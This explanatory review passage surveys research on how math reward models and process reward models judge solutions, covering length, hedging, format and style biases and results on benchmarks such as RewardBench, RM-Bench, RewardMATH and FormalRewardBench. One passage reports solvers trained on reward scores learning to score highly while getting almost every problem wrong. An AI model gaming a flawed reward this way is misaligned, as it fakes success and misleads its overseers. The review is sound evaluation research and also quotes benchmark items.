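Xu and colleagues deliberately studied models trained to predict correctness, not models trained on preference pairs, so the comparison loss can't explain their results. The results show that a classification loss can also produce a score that depends little on the question, but they don't show how far a preference-trained model shares this weakness.

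### Equations without words

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, did train on preferences, but between steps rather than whole solutions. They split the solver's work between two instances of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One described the next step in words, without calculating, and the other carried it out in equations. For the rectangle, the words might be "find the width from the perimeter and the length", and the equation (20 − 12) / 2 = 4.

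The preferences came from Monte Carlo tree search. For each training problem, a program grows a tree of partial solutions, spends more time on promising branches, and records how often each step leads to the right final answer as that step's value. Ma and colleagues ran 500 rounds of search per problem and paired steps whose values differed by more than 0.7. As with the Monte Carlo labels in the previous section, the preferred step is the one more likely to lead to the right answer, which may not be the valid one.

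They trained separate reward models on different parts of the same data. Each then guided the solver, which proposed five candidates for every step and continued from the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with reward models built on two different networks:

| What the reward model reads | GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2-7B | MATH, Qwen2-7B |
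|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5 | 31.2 | 78.5 | 31.2 |
| Words and equations | 86.2 | 38.6 | 82.9 | 35.6 |
| All equations so far, no words | 85.8 | 39.6 | 83.8 | 35.1 |
| Newest equation only | 82.1 | 37.5 | 81.7 | 33.1 |
| Everything so far, plus the next step in words | 79.4 | 31.0 | 81.7 | 31.4 |

Removing the words made almost no difference. Over 20 runs, the first two kinds of reward model did not differ significantly on either benchmark, with p-values from 0.44 to 0.89. The researchers infer that a step-level reward model doesn't need natural language. They also infer that the models can judge logical coherence in mathematical notation, because all the equations together work better than the newest one alone. They infer from the poor results in the last row that the models struggle to judge it in words.

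The inference that words are unnecessary holds for this set-up because the words contained no calculations and the equations usually show which plan the solver followed. The error in the cosine solution would remain if the words were removed, because the false formula is itself an equation. A proof written mostly in sentences would lose much more.

Coherence between steps can explain only part of the gain from the equations. The row for the newest equation shows that this equation alone produces between half and three quarters of the gain, and none of that share can come from checking a step against earlier ones. A single equation can reveal an arithmetic slip, but not the false width in the rectangle problem, because 20 − 12 = 8 is correct arithmetic. The rest of the gain depends on earlier equations, but it could come from a check of the logic or from something simpler, such as whether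 the step reuses numbers that have already appeared.

The labels may partly explain the trouble with words. A planned step got its value only after the second Llama instance had carried it out, so a good plan followed by an arithmetic mistake could get a lower value than a worse plan. The failure also wasn't uniform, since judging the plan helped as much as judging the newest equation with Qwen2-7B on GSM8K.

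The guided searches also tended to choose solutions with fewer steps, although Ma and colleagues had not built in a preference for short ones. They suspect this happened because the tree search did not explore promising branches enough. Even with more exploration, success rates could favour short solutions, because each extra step gives the solver another chance to make a mistake.

### Harmless rewording and broken logic

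Tiwari and colleagues edited the solutions themselves as well as the questions. They took solutions from ProcessBench and had GPT-4o make eight kinds of change, some harmless and some meant to break the logic. GPT-4o also checked that each edit had the intended effect, and the researchers inspected those that moved a score by more than 0.5. They then compared the scores before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1:

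| Edit | Average change, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Average change, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question shuffled | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question altered | −0.85 | −0.45 |

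Harmless edits barely change either score. As in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, altering numbers affects the scores much more than removing the question does, and also more than shuffling it.

According to the paper's text, Skywork's score most often fell by about 0.8 after shuffling while Qwen's stayed high, but the paper's averages show a larger fall for Qwen. The shuffling test therefore can't show which model is better at detecting a mismatched question.

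The Qwen model's average scores contradict Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that process reward models work mainly as "fluency detectors" and not as verifiers of reasoning. A fluency detector should respond to rewording and miss a smoothly written false assumption, but the Qwen score falls by 0.01 after rephrasing and by 0.78 after a false assumption is introduced. The description fits their later experiments better, in which solvers trained on the scores learned to score highly while getting almost every problem wrong.

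The Qwen model does miss some added assumptions. Its score changes after such edits cluster near −1 and near 0. If every score had either fallen by 1 or stayed the same, an average of −0.78 would mean that the model missed about one edited solution in five. Agrawal and colleagues attribute such leniency partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones. Even a failed solution often contains many correct steps before its first error.

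Skywork's score may also have changed little after the same edit because it estimates the chance of success, and an unnecessary assumption may leave the final answer unchanged. In one example, the inserted text assumes that two numbers, a and b, are both greater than 20, and the solution continues as before. A fall of 0.15 could then be a reasonable forecast, even though it would be a poor judgement of validity. The Qwen model learned to judge steps, and Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score as the solution's score, so one bad step is enough to lower it.

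Sun and colleagues wrote deliberately flawed solutions with right answers, and the results on these also count against the idea that the score simply detects fluency. Some of the solutions argue in a circle, asserting the answer in confident academic prose without deriving it. Three process reward models and Jev, another model built to give judgements, flagged between 74% and 91% of these circular solutions, but only 18% to 49% of the solutions from which the researchers had deleted an essential step. The deletions may have been harder to catch because a missing step leaves no false sentence to flag.

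The score also responds to the final answer. The same four models flagged 69.5% to 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but 41.6% to 67.8% of the damaged solutions with right answers. The two sets contain different errors, so the final answer may not explain the whole difference.

The four language models reversed many verdicts when Sun and colleagues altered the final answer in the text. When the researchers left the text unchanged and instead replaced the models' internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one, between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed. Whether a bare reward score depends on the answer in the same way is untested.

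### The cue that each experiment isolates

| Study | What the reward models learned from | What changed | Cue isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Labels of correctness | The question, or how much of the solution remained | Agreement between question and solution, and completeness |
| Ma and colleagues | Preferences between steps | The words, or the earlier equations | Mathematical notation, especially the newest equation |
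| Tiwari and colleagues | Estimated success (Skywork) or validity of steps (Qwen) | The wording, the question or the assumptions | Wording, as distinct from content |

The experiments also test different things. Ma and colleagues trained a new reward model for each kind of input, so their results show which information is enough to learn from, but a model trained on both words and equations might still rely heavily on the words. The other two studies altered the input to models that were already trained, which shows what those models use.

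Scores can also change with little effect on selection accuracy. Removing the question lowers Skywork 7B's score by 0.20 on average, but its best-of-16 accuracy by only 0.2 points. Like a problem's offset, an equal fall in every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged, though it could still push sound solutions below a fixed cut-off.

None of the three studies tested the effect of changing only one symbol in the working, so they provide little evidence about subtle errors. They also did not include the ordinary preference-trained reward model, which learns from pairs of whole solutions.

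### Length, hedging and answer format

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five ordinary reward models. For each GSM8K problem, they collected a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Padding doesn't affect correctness, so a reward model should choose the padded solution over the incorrect one as often as it chooses the original correct one.

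None of the five models did. An older DeBERTa-based model was at chance in choosing between short correct solutions and incorrect ones, but usually favoured the correct solution once it was padded. Several newer models did the reverse, more often scoring a short wrong solution above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest this went too far.

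To reduce the effect, the researchers looked for a direction in the network's representations that corresponds to length. They subtracted the average representation of the short correct solutions from that of the padded ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed the part of each representation h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

The reward model's last layer computes the score from h′ as usual, so this needs no retraining. On held-out GSM8K problems with 64 solutions each, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length therefore has only a small effect on ordinary selection, where the candidates vary much less in length than the padded solutions did.

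Hedging had a larger effect and could outweigh the content of an answer. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% across four sets of questions, one of them mathematical. The models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt.

The score also responds to the answer's format. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the answer formats that distinguish correct from incorrect solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and ranking accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on format would have fallen below 5%, so content still determined the ranking of most pairs, but the swap reversed the ranking of at least a fifth of them.

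Evidence conflicts on whether length affects the scores of process reward models. Tiwari and colleagues found almost no effect, but Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *CoLD* that longer steps get higher scores even when their meaning is unchanged. They lengthened steps by repeating text or having a language model rewrite them more wordily. They then devised a correction for length. When they applied it to a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model choosing among 16 solutions, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 45.0% to 49.0%, and the chosen solutions became 44% shorter on average.

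The gain suggests that length had been influencing the model's choices. But if the solver's longer attempts were wrong more often, favouring short ones would have helped even a reward model with no length bias.

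## Can these models tell a correct solution from a nearly identical wrong one?

A reward model's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones depends heavily on the pairs it judges. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a preference-trained model from 2024, chose the correct solution in 97% of the mathematics pairs in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). In *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), it chose correctly in 66% of the mathematics pairs when both solutions had the same style, but in 28% when the wrong one was more elaborate, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

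### Human solutions against GPT-4 mistakes

Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench has 447 mathematics pairs, each matching a reference solution with a wrong one from PRM800K. PRM800K is a collection of machine-written solutions that Lightman and colleagues had people label step by step. RewardBench's Reasoning category also has pairs that differ by only one or two tokens, but those are programming tasks.

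People tend to skip steps that a language model writes out, so the human-written solutions differ from GPT-4's wrong ones in appearance as well as correctness. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that this difference and the use of only one wrong solution per problem make the scores unreliable. Their project page also cites findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong.

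Several reward models score above 95% on these pairs. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who developed AceMath, think the difference in style may partly explain such high scores. Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats and found that they also contribute to the high scores.

### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, RewardMATH, from MATH500. GPT-4 rewrote the human solution to each problem so that the correct solution, like the wrong ones, was machine-written. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that the nine wrong solutions to each problem came from a pool of 14 language models. A reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time.

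The drop from RewardBench to RewardMATH has two possible causes. The correct solution must beat nine wrong ones instead of one, and the wrong solutions may also be harder to recognise. To roughly separate these causes, the third column below shows how often a model would win nine comparisons in a row if it won each as often as it does on RewardBench. The other figures come from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who took some of them from Kim and colleagues.

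| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | Nine wins in a row at that rate | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 89% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 75% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 95.1% | 64% | 34.0% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 62% | 37.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 94.4% | 60% | 17.2% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 11% | 51.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6% | 50% | 57.8% |
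| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 69% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 77% | 68.9% |

The third column treats the nine comparisons as independent. They aren't quite, because all nine include the same correct solution, but the differences in the table are too large for this to matter much.

The first four models are general reward models, and they do far worse than the number of competing solutions can explain. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B should have succeeded about 75% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Much of its success on RewardBench must have depended on features that RewardMATH removes, such as differences between human and machine writing.

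Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B succeeds about as often as its RewardBench accuracy predicts, and the AceMath models come fairly close. All three were trained on machine-written solutions to mathematics problems, so relying on that contrast would have helped them less in training. Such training isn't enough by itself, since Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B was also trained on machine-written solutions and did worst of all. Liu, Chen and colleagues credit the better results to training on solutions from many different language models.

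Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B did better on RewardMATH than on RewardBench, relative to chance. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that this process reward model scored the human solutions in RewardBench too low because they lack steps that machine-written solutions usually include. If so, the difference in style lowered this model's RewardBench score, although it raised the scores of the general models.

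Kim and colleagues also asked language models to grade each solution. GPT-4o succeeded on 26% of the problems, and most models outside the GPT-4 family succeeded on close to 0%. Many gave the right and wrong solutions the same grade, which counts as a failure.

In RewardMATH, GPT-4 wrote every correct solution, while the wrong ones came from many models, so a reward model that favors GPT-4's style still has an advantage. A model can also choose the correct solution without finding the errors in the others. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B picks the one correct solution out of ten more than two thirds of the time, yet its F1 for locating first errors on ProcessBench is only 38.9.

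### Varying the style separately from the answer

For RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o write several solutions to each problem from the MATH dataset. They kept one that reached the right answer and one that didn't, and dropped problems where all the solutions were right or all were wrong. This left 529 pairs. The same model wrote both solutions in each pair, so they don't reflect different authors' styles. The right solutions and the wrong solutions both average 720 tokens.

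One problem is to find the domain of tan(arccos(x²)), the values of x for which it is defined. The tangent is undefined at π/2, and arccos(0) = π/2, so the domain is every x from −1 to 1 except 0. The wrong solution correctly states that arccos(0) = π/2 but then excludes x² = 1 instead of x² = 0. Its answer, [−1, 1), wrongly includes 0 and leaves out 1.

These pairs are closer than those in RewardBench, but each contains two separate attempts at a problem rather than a solution and an edited copy. Liu, Yao and colleagues illustrate a one-word change with a question about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a correct answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false answer scored 4.66.

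To study style, the researchers made three versions of every solution. GPT-4o's original is detailed and has Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. The second version has the same content in plain text, and the third is a short summary. Pairing every version of the right solution with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

- **Normal:** both solutions have the same style.
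- **Easy:** the correct solution is the more elaborate one.
- **Hard:** the wrong solution is the more elaborate one.

The mathematics results for six of the 36 models show how much these groups can differ:

| Reward model | Normal | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 71.6% | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.2% | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9% | 87.6% | 28.4% |
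| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 60.2% | 76.2% | 43.0% |
| Tulu 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | 50.9% | 88.1% | 13.9% |
| Tulu 13B, trained on Nectar preferences | 47.8% | 32.1% | 63.6% |

Liu, Yao and colleagues conclude that many reward models are closer to "style preference models". The Skywork model fits this description when two solutions differ in style, since it usually chooses the more elaborate one whether or not it is correct. But when the styles match, it chooses the correct solution in about two thirds of pairs, so it also responds to content.

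The two Tulu models show why the hard score can mislead on its own. Neither reliably ranks the correct solution above the wrong one when the styles match. One usually picks the elaborate solution, which gives it a hard score of 14%, and the other usually picks the concise one, which gives it 64%. The second model's hard score is close to those of the InternLM2 models, but its normal score is below chance. The normal score is a better measure of mathematical judgement, and the highest among all 36 models was 71.6%.

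The Tulu models are among eight trained on four general preference datasets, with 60,000 pairs sampled from each. Each dataset produced one ordinary reward model and one DPO model, which derives its score from a language model's probabilities. The eight models' normal scores in mathematics ranged from 47.8% to 56.3%. Training on which assistant responses people prefer taught both kinds of model almost nothing about which mathematical solution was right.

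Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score higher on RM-Bench train better language models, using four of the Tulu reward models. The language models' performance on tests of mathematics, programming and safety had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with RM-Bench scores, compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. This suggests that RM-Bench, the harder benchmark, is the better predictor, but four reward models are too few to establish it. Kim and colleagues report a strong correlation of the same kind for RewardMATH and almost none for RewardBench.

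### Scores of newer reward models

The 2024 results no longer describe the best reward models. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M at 96 overall on RM-Bench, which is the plain average of its scores in four subject areas. Even if the model scored 100 in the other three areas, it would need at least 84 in mathematics, compared with the 2024 Skywork model's 60.6.

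A mathematics score of 84 is the average of the scores on normal, easy and hard pairs, so the hard score must be at least 52%, even if the other two are perfect. Reward models of this size can therefore do better than the older model's 28%. The benchmark's problems come from the widely used MATH dataset, so part of the gain could come from training data that resembles them.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) uses one good response and three bad ones for most of its prompts, so guessing earns 25% on those. Wizwand lists the same Skywork model at 86.5 overall. The benchmark covers six areas, and if they count equally, the model could have scored as low as 19% in mathematics.

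A model that scores well on pairs also won't necessarily judge single answers well. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a closely related Skywork-Reward-V2 model did only moderately well on single answers.

### Lean proofs with one thing changed

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests much smaller differences, using pairs of proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The checker determines which proof in each pair is correct, so the labels don't depend on a person's reading or a matching final answer.

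The problems come from MiniF2F, a set of 488 competition-style problems translated into Lean. The correct proofs are by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a language model trained to write Lean. Ulusan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to make five kinds of wrong proof:

- **One-point change.** The model alters one name or symbol in a correct proof. For example, a proof that a < b and b < c imply a < c cites its two assumptions in the wrong order.
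- **Misleading comments.** The model adds comments to a real failed proof, explaining its steps as if they were right.
- **Python code.** The model writes a Python program that tries to solve the problem, where the task calls for a Lean proof.
- **Typical mistakes.** The model writes a proof with an error that theorem-proving models often make, such as using a rule about 0 + n where the proof needs one about n + 0.
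- **Long wrong proof.** The model writes an elaborate proof with many intermediate results, and the proof fails.

Except for the Python programs, every wrong proof had to parse in Lean but fail its check. A filter removed trivial errors. The researchers sampled 50 pairs of each kind, 250 in all, and inspected ten of each kind by hand. Only the wrong proofs made by changing a correct proof at one point are near-copies of it. In the other four kinds, the correct and wrong proofs come from different sources and may differ in many ways.

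Ulusan and colleagues scored each judging model in two ways. In the pointwise test, the model marks each proof separately and succeeds only if the correct proof gets the higher mark, so ties count as failures. In the pairwise test, the model sees both proofs together, once in each order, and succeeds only if it chooses the correct one both times. A model that guessed each time would succeed on 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first proof would get 0%.

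| Model | Type | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 62.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | Trained as a judge | 52.8% | 42.8% |
| Selene-1-70B | Trained as a judge | 46.8% | 44.4% |
| CompassJudger-1-14B | Trained as a judge | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | Trained to prove theorems | 36.4% | 24.4% |
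| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Trained to prove theorems | 13.7% | 9.4% |

The strongest models here date from late 2025, so the scores don't show how well the general models of late 2026 would do.

The pairwise scores are lower than ordinary accuracy would be. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second, an average of 77%. GPT-5.2 averaged 64% and CompassJudger-1-14B averaged 47%, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first but 9.8% when it came second, so it nearly always picked the first proof.

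Of the 26 models Ulusan and colleagues tested, 17 scored above the pairwise guessing rate of 25%, though two of those did so by less than a point. Against that baseline, their conclusion that most models perform at or below chance is too harsh.

### Results for each kind of wrong proof

The pairwise results by kind of error differ widely:

| Model | Python code | Long wrong proof | Typical mistakes | One-point change | Misleading comments |
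|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 60% | 50% | 46% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 36% | 46% | 26% | 40% |
| Selene-1-70B (judge) | 96% | 20% | 18% | 44% | 44% |
| LMUnit-72B (judge) | 94% | 22% | 12% | 32% | 24% |
| CompassJudger-1-14B (judge) | 100% | 2% | 12% | 28% | 34% |
| RISE-Judge-7B (judge) | 96% | 0% | 8% | 16% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (general) | 94% | 4% | 14% | 32% | 44% |

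Each figure rests on 50 pairs, so a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

Five of the seven judges with published pairwise results reject the Python code at least 94% of the time. On long wrong proofs, all seven score between 0% and 22%, which is worse than guessing. A judge could score this low by changing its choice when the order of the proofs changes, or by choosing the wrong proof in both orders.

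In the published figures, CompassJudger-1-14B chose the correct solution in all 50 Python pairs. Of the other 200 pairs, it chose correctly in both orders on 38, chose wrongly in both on 102, and changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 60. A model that guessed would choose wrongly in both orders on about 50. The judge therefore seems to have preferred something about the wrong proofs. For the long ones, this may well have been their length and apparent sophistication.

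Ulusan and colleagues take the contrast between results on Python code and on long proofs as evidence that preference training teaches models to tell solutions apart by surface features, not to reason formally. The judges' results fit this description, but they don't show that preference training is the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a general coding model that wasn't trained as a judge, shows the same pattern, with 94% on Python code and 4% on long wrong proofs.

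The one-point changes support the claim even less. The judges succeed on 16% to 44% of them, and the general models from leading developers on 18% to 46%. Both groups include models that do no better than guessing. If preference training prevented models from detecting small errors, the judges should have done clearly worse than the general models on these pairs.

Con-J-Qwen2-7B, another judge, is also an exception. In the pointwise test, it gave the correct proof a higher mark in 62% of the pairs with long wrong proofs and 54% of those with one-point changes, compared with 60% and 52% for Claude Opus 4.5. Con-J did much worse than Claude on pairs with misleading comments, at 20% against 68%. Its weakness seems to be susceptibility to these comments, not a general inability to judge long proofs.

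The judges in FormalRewardBench are also language models that write a verdict. FormalRewardBench did not test any ordinary preference-trained reward model, which outputs only a score, so its results can't show whether the comparison loss makes such a model unable to detect a change at a single point in a solution.

### Failures that may not be missed errors

Some low scores probably have other causes. In the paper's text, most general models from leading developers score 94% to 100% on Python code, but in its tables they score 30% to 72%. GPT-5.2 can tell Python from Lean, so its 38% suggests that it misunderstood the task or that the program failed to read some of its verdicts.

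Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 0% in the pairwise test and gave the same result in both orders on 98.4% of pairs. Ulusan and colleagues interpret this as consistently choosing the wrong proof, but the model's output more likely contained no usable verdict. If it had consistently chosen the wrong proof, reversing its answers would have made it an excellent detector.

The overall scores also seem to leave out some pairs. Claude Opus 4.5's results by error type add up to 140 successes in 250 pairs, or 56.0%, but its overall score is 59.8%, which matches 140 out of 234. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pointwise results add up to 28 successes, or 11.2% of 250 pairs, but its published score is 50.9%, which matches 28 out of 55. Its high place in the pointwise ranking may therefore be based on about a fifth of the benchmark.

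A proof can also fail in Lean without containing a false mathematical statement. In Ulusan and colleagues' example of a long wrong proof, the goal is to show that n + 0 = n. The proof establishes that n + 0 = 0 + n and 0 + n = n, which together give the result. The researchers say its only fault is that the last line calls a command that can't complete the proof. A mathematician would accept the argument on paper, so rejecting it requires knowledge of how Lean's commands behave.

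## Which training labels teach a model to find errors?

A final-answer label shows that a solution went wrong, but not where. Step labels also show where, but they are much more expensive to collect. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, made the first thorough comparison of the two, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model.

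The study measured final-answer error (the share of problems answered wrongly) and trace error (the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step). To estimate trace error, people read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten systems.

The best-known result, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, does not compare step labels with final-answer labels. The 14.0% comes from earlier work that prompted Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples. The 3.4% comes from a solver that first imitated human-written solutions and then trained on the scores of an outcome reward model, which learned only from final answers.

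A closer comparison keeps the solver fixed and changes only how the system chooses among 96 solutions per problem:

| Method of choosing | Trace error | Range | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% | 22.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% | 14.8% |
| Process reward model | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% | 14.1% |

The low end of each range counts a step as wrong only if both annotators rejected it, and the high end counts it if either did. The 0.9-point difference between the two reward models is much smaller than these ranges. Either model removes most of the flawed reasoning that majority voting leaves in.

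The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels either. Uesato and colleagues had human step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they initialized the process reward model with the outcome reward model's parameters. The process reward model had therefore learned from both kinds of label.

They also found that the outcome reward model's predictions for individual steps matched human step labels more closely than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. A false step in a grade-school problem rarely leads to the right answer, so a final-answer label there is nearly as informative as a judgement of the reasoning.

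### PRM800K and two defects of final-answer labels

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the MATH data set, and collected far more labels. Their own data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They could mark a step neutral if it was subtly misleading, or if it was valid but unhelpful.

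To make the most of the annotators' time, the researchers mainly showed them solutions with wrong final answers that the current reward model rated highly, because each must contain an error the model had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way worked about as well as collecting 2.6 times as much data.

The largest process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, while the outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. However, the outcome model's training set was about ten times larger than the process model's and contained none of the deliberately chosen hard cases.

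Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with smaller models. They gave the same solutions three kinds of label, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators:

- **Step labels** from the large reward model, up to the first wrong step.
- **One verdict per solution** from the large reward model, with no location.
- **Final-answer labels**, from checking the answer against the reference.

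Solution D in the rectangle problem reaches the right area through a wrong width and a wrong formula. It is labeled correct if only the final answer is checked, but incorrect if the whole solution is judged accurately. Step labels also identify the width as an error.

Step labels gave the best selection of solutions at every amount of training data, and whole-solution verdicts did noticeably better than final-answer labels. Final-answer labels therefore have two separate defects, since they mark some bad reasoning as correct and don't show where an error is. Every model in the experiment was a classifier, so the comparison loss did not affect these results.

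The experiment measured only how well a model chose the best of up to 500 solutions, not whether it could locate errors. The labels also included any mistakes the large reward model made.

These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model trained on PRM800K was worse than majority voting at selecting solutions. One difference is that OpenAI's solver generated both the labelled solutions and the candidates in Lightman's large-scale test, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the labels to train a model that judged Qwen's solutions.

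### Consensus filtering

Monte Carlo labels are cheap but confuse a step's validity with its chance of success, and a language model acting as judge makes mistakes of its own. Zhang and colleagues combined the two for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM:

1. The Monte Carlo method places the error at the first step from which all eight continuations fail.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads the same solution and judges it step by step. Its first rejected step gives a second location.
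3. A program keeps the solution only if the two methods agree on the location, or agree that there is no error.

About 40% of 860,000 solutions survived this filter.

Agreement between two methods is informative because methods that err for different reasons seldom pick the same wrong step. Suppose each method is right 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over five wrong positions. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on the correct position in 36% of cases and on a wrong one in 3.2%. Keeping only the solutions where they agree retains 39% of the total, and 92% of those labels are right. In practice, both methods will probably err on the same hard solutions, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

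The filter also changes which errors appear in the reward model's training data. Monte Carlo labeling can mark the false first step of solution 2 in the counting problem as correct. If the judge rejects that step, the two methods disagree and the program discards the solution. The remaining data should therefore contain few flawed solutions with right answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still locates the error in about half of such solutions in ProcessBench, so what it learns from failed solutions evidently helps it find errors in solutions with right answers.

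A model trained on the filtered labels, which made up only 40% of the data, did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly differed among the three models.

The released models score much higher, with an average F1 of 73.5 at 7 billion parameters and 78.3 at 72 billion. Filtering the 860,000 solutions only matched the 46.5 from the judge's labels, so filtering cannot explain the whole rise. More data probably contributed. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million.

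In that larger experiment, yes-or-no Monte Carlo labels performed about as well as labels that record the proportion of successful continuations before filtering, but much better after it. A valid step from which only three of eight continuations succeed gets a proportional label of 0.375, which makes it harder to distinguish from an invalid step.

The smaller released model beats the model trained on PRM800K by 17 points, although both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The machine-labelled data drew on about 500,000 problems, compared with PRM800K's 12,000, and Qwen models wrote its solutions, so the gap doesn't show that machine labels are more accurate than human ones.

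### What step-trained models still miss

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether process reward models can recognise different kinds of fault. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a specified fault. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

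The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising faulty ones. People scored 83.8 overall and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2, the best of 14 process reward models:

| Fault in the solution | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Average of 14 process reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
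| Missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 60.3 | 54.4 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 71.1 | 58.1 |
| Slightly altered statement that still looks right | 82.1 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| Rule used where it does not apply | 81.3 | 72.2 | 56.3 |
| False statement | 84.8 | 73.7 | 61.5 |
| False statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 | 64.2 |
| None (a different correct solution) | 96.2 | 99.4 | 95.3 |

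Redundancy, circular reasoning and missing conditions are the hardest errors to detect. Scores on them overstate a model's ability because most steps are correct, so a model that approved every step would still score about 47 on redundancy, 42 on circular reasoning and 45 on missing conditions. By this comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B barely detects redundant steps.

A redundant step, however, is not an error. It can be true, so learning to reject invalid steps does not teach a model to reject redundant ones. Missing conditions are more serious because the argument may fail without them, even if every written sentence is true. On the slightly altered statements, which come closest to subtle errors, the model scores 11 points below people.

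How well a model scores also depends on which faults the benchmark tests. Skywork-PRM-7B scores 65.1 on PRMBench, almost level with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 65.5, but on ProcessBench it scores only 42.1 against Qwen's 73.5. Skywork does better on redundancy, circular reasoning and missing conditions.

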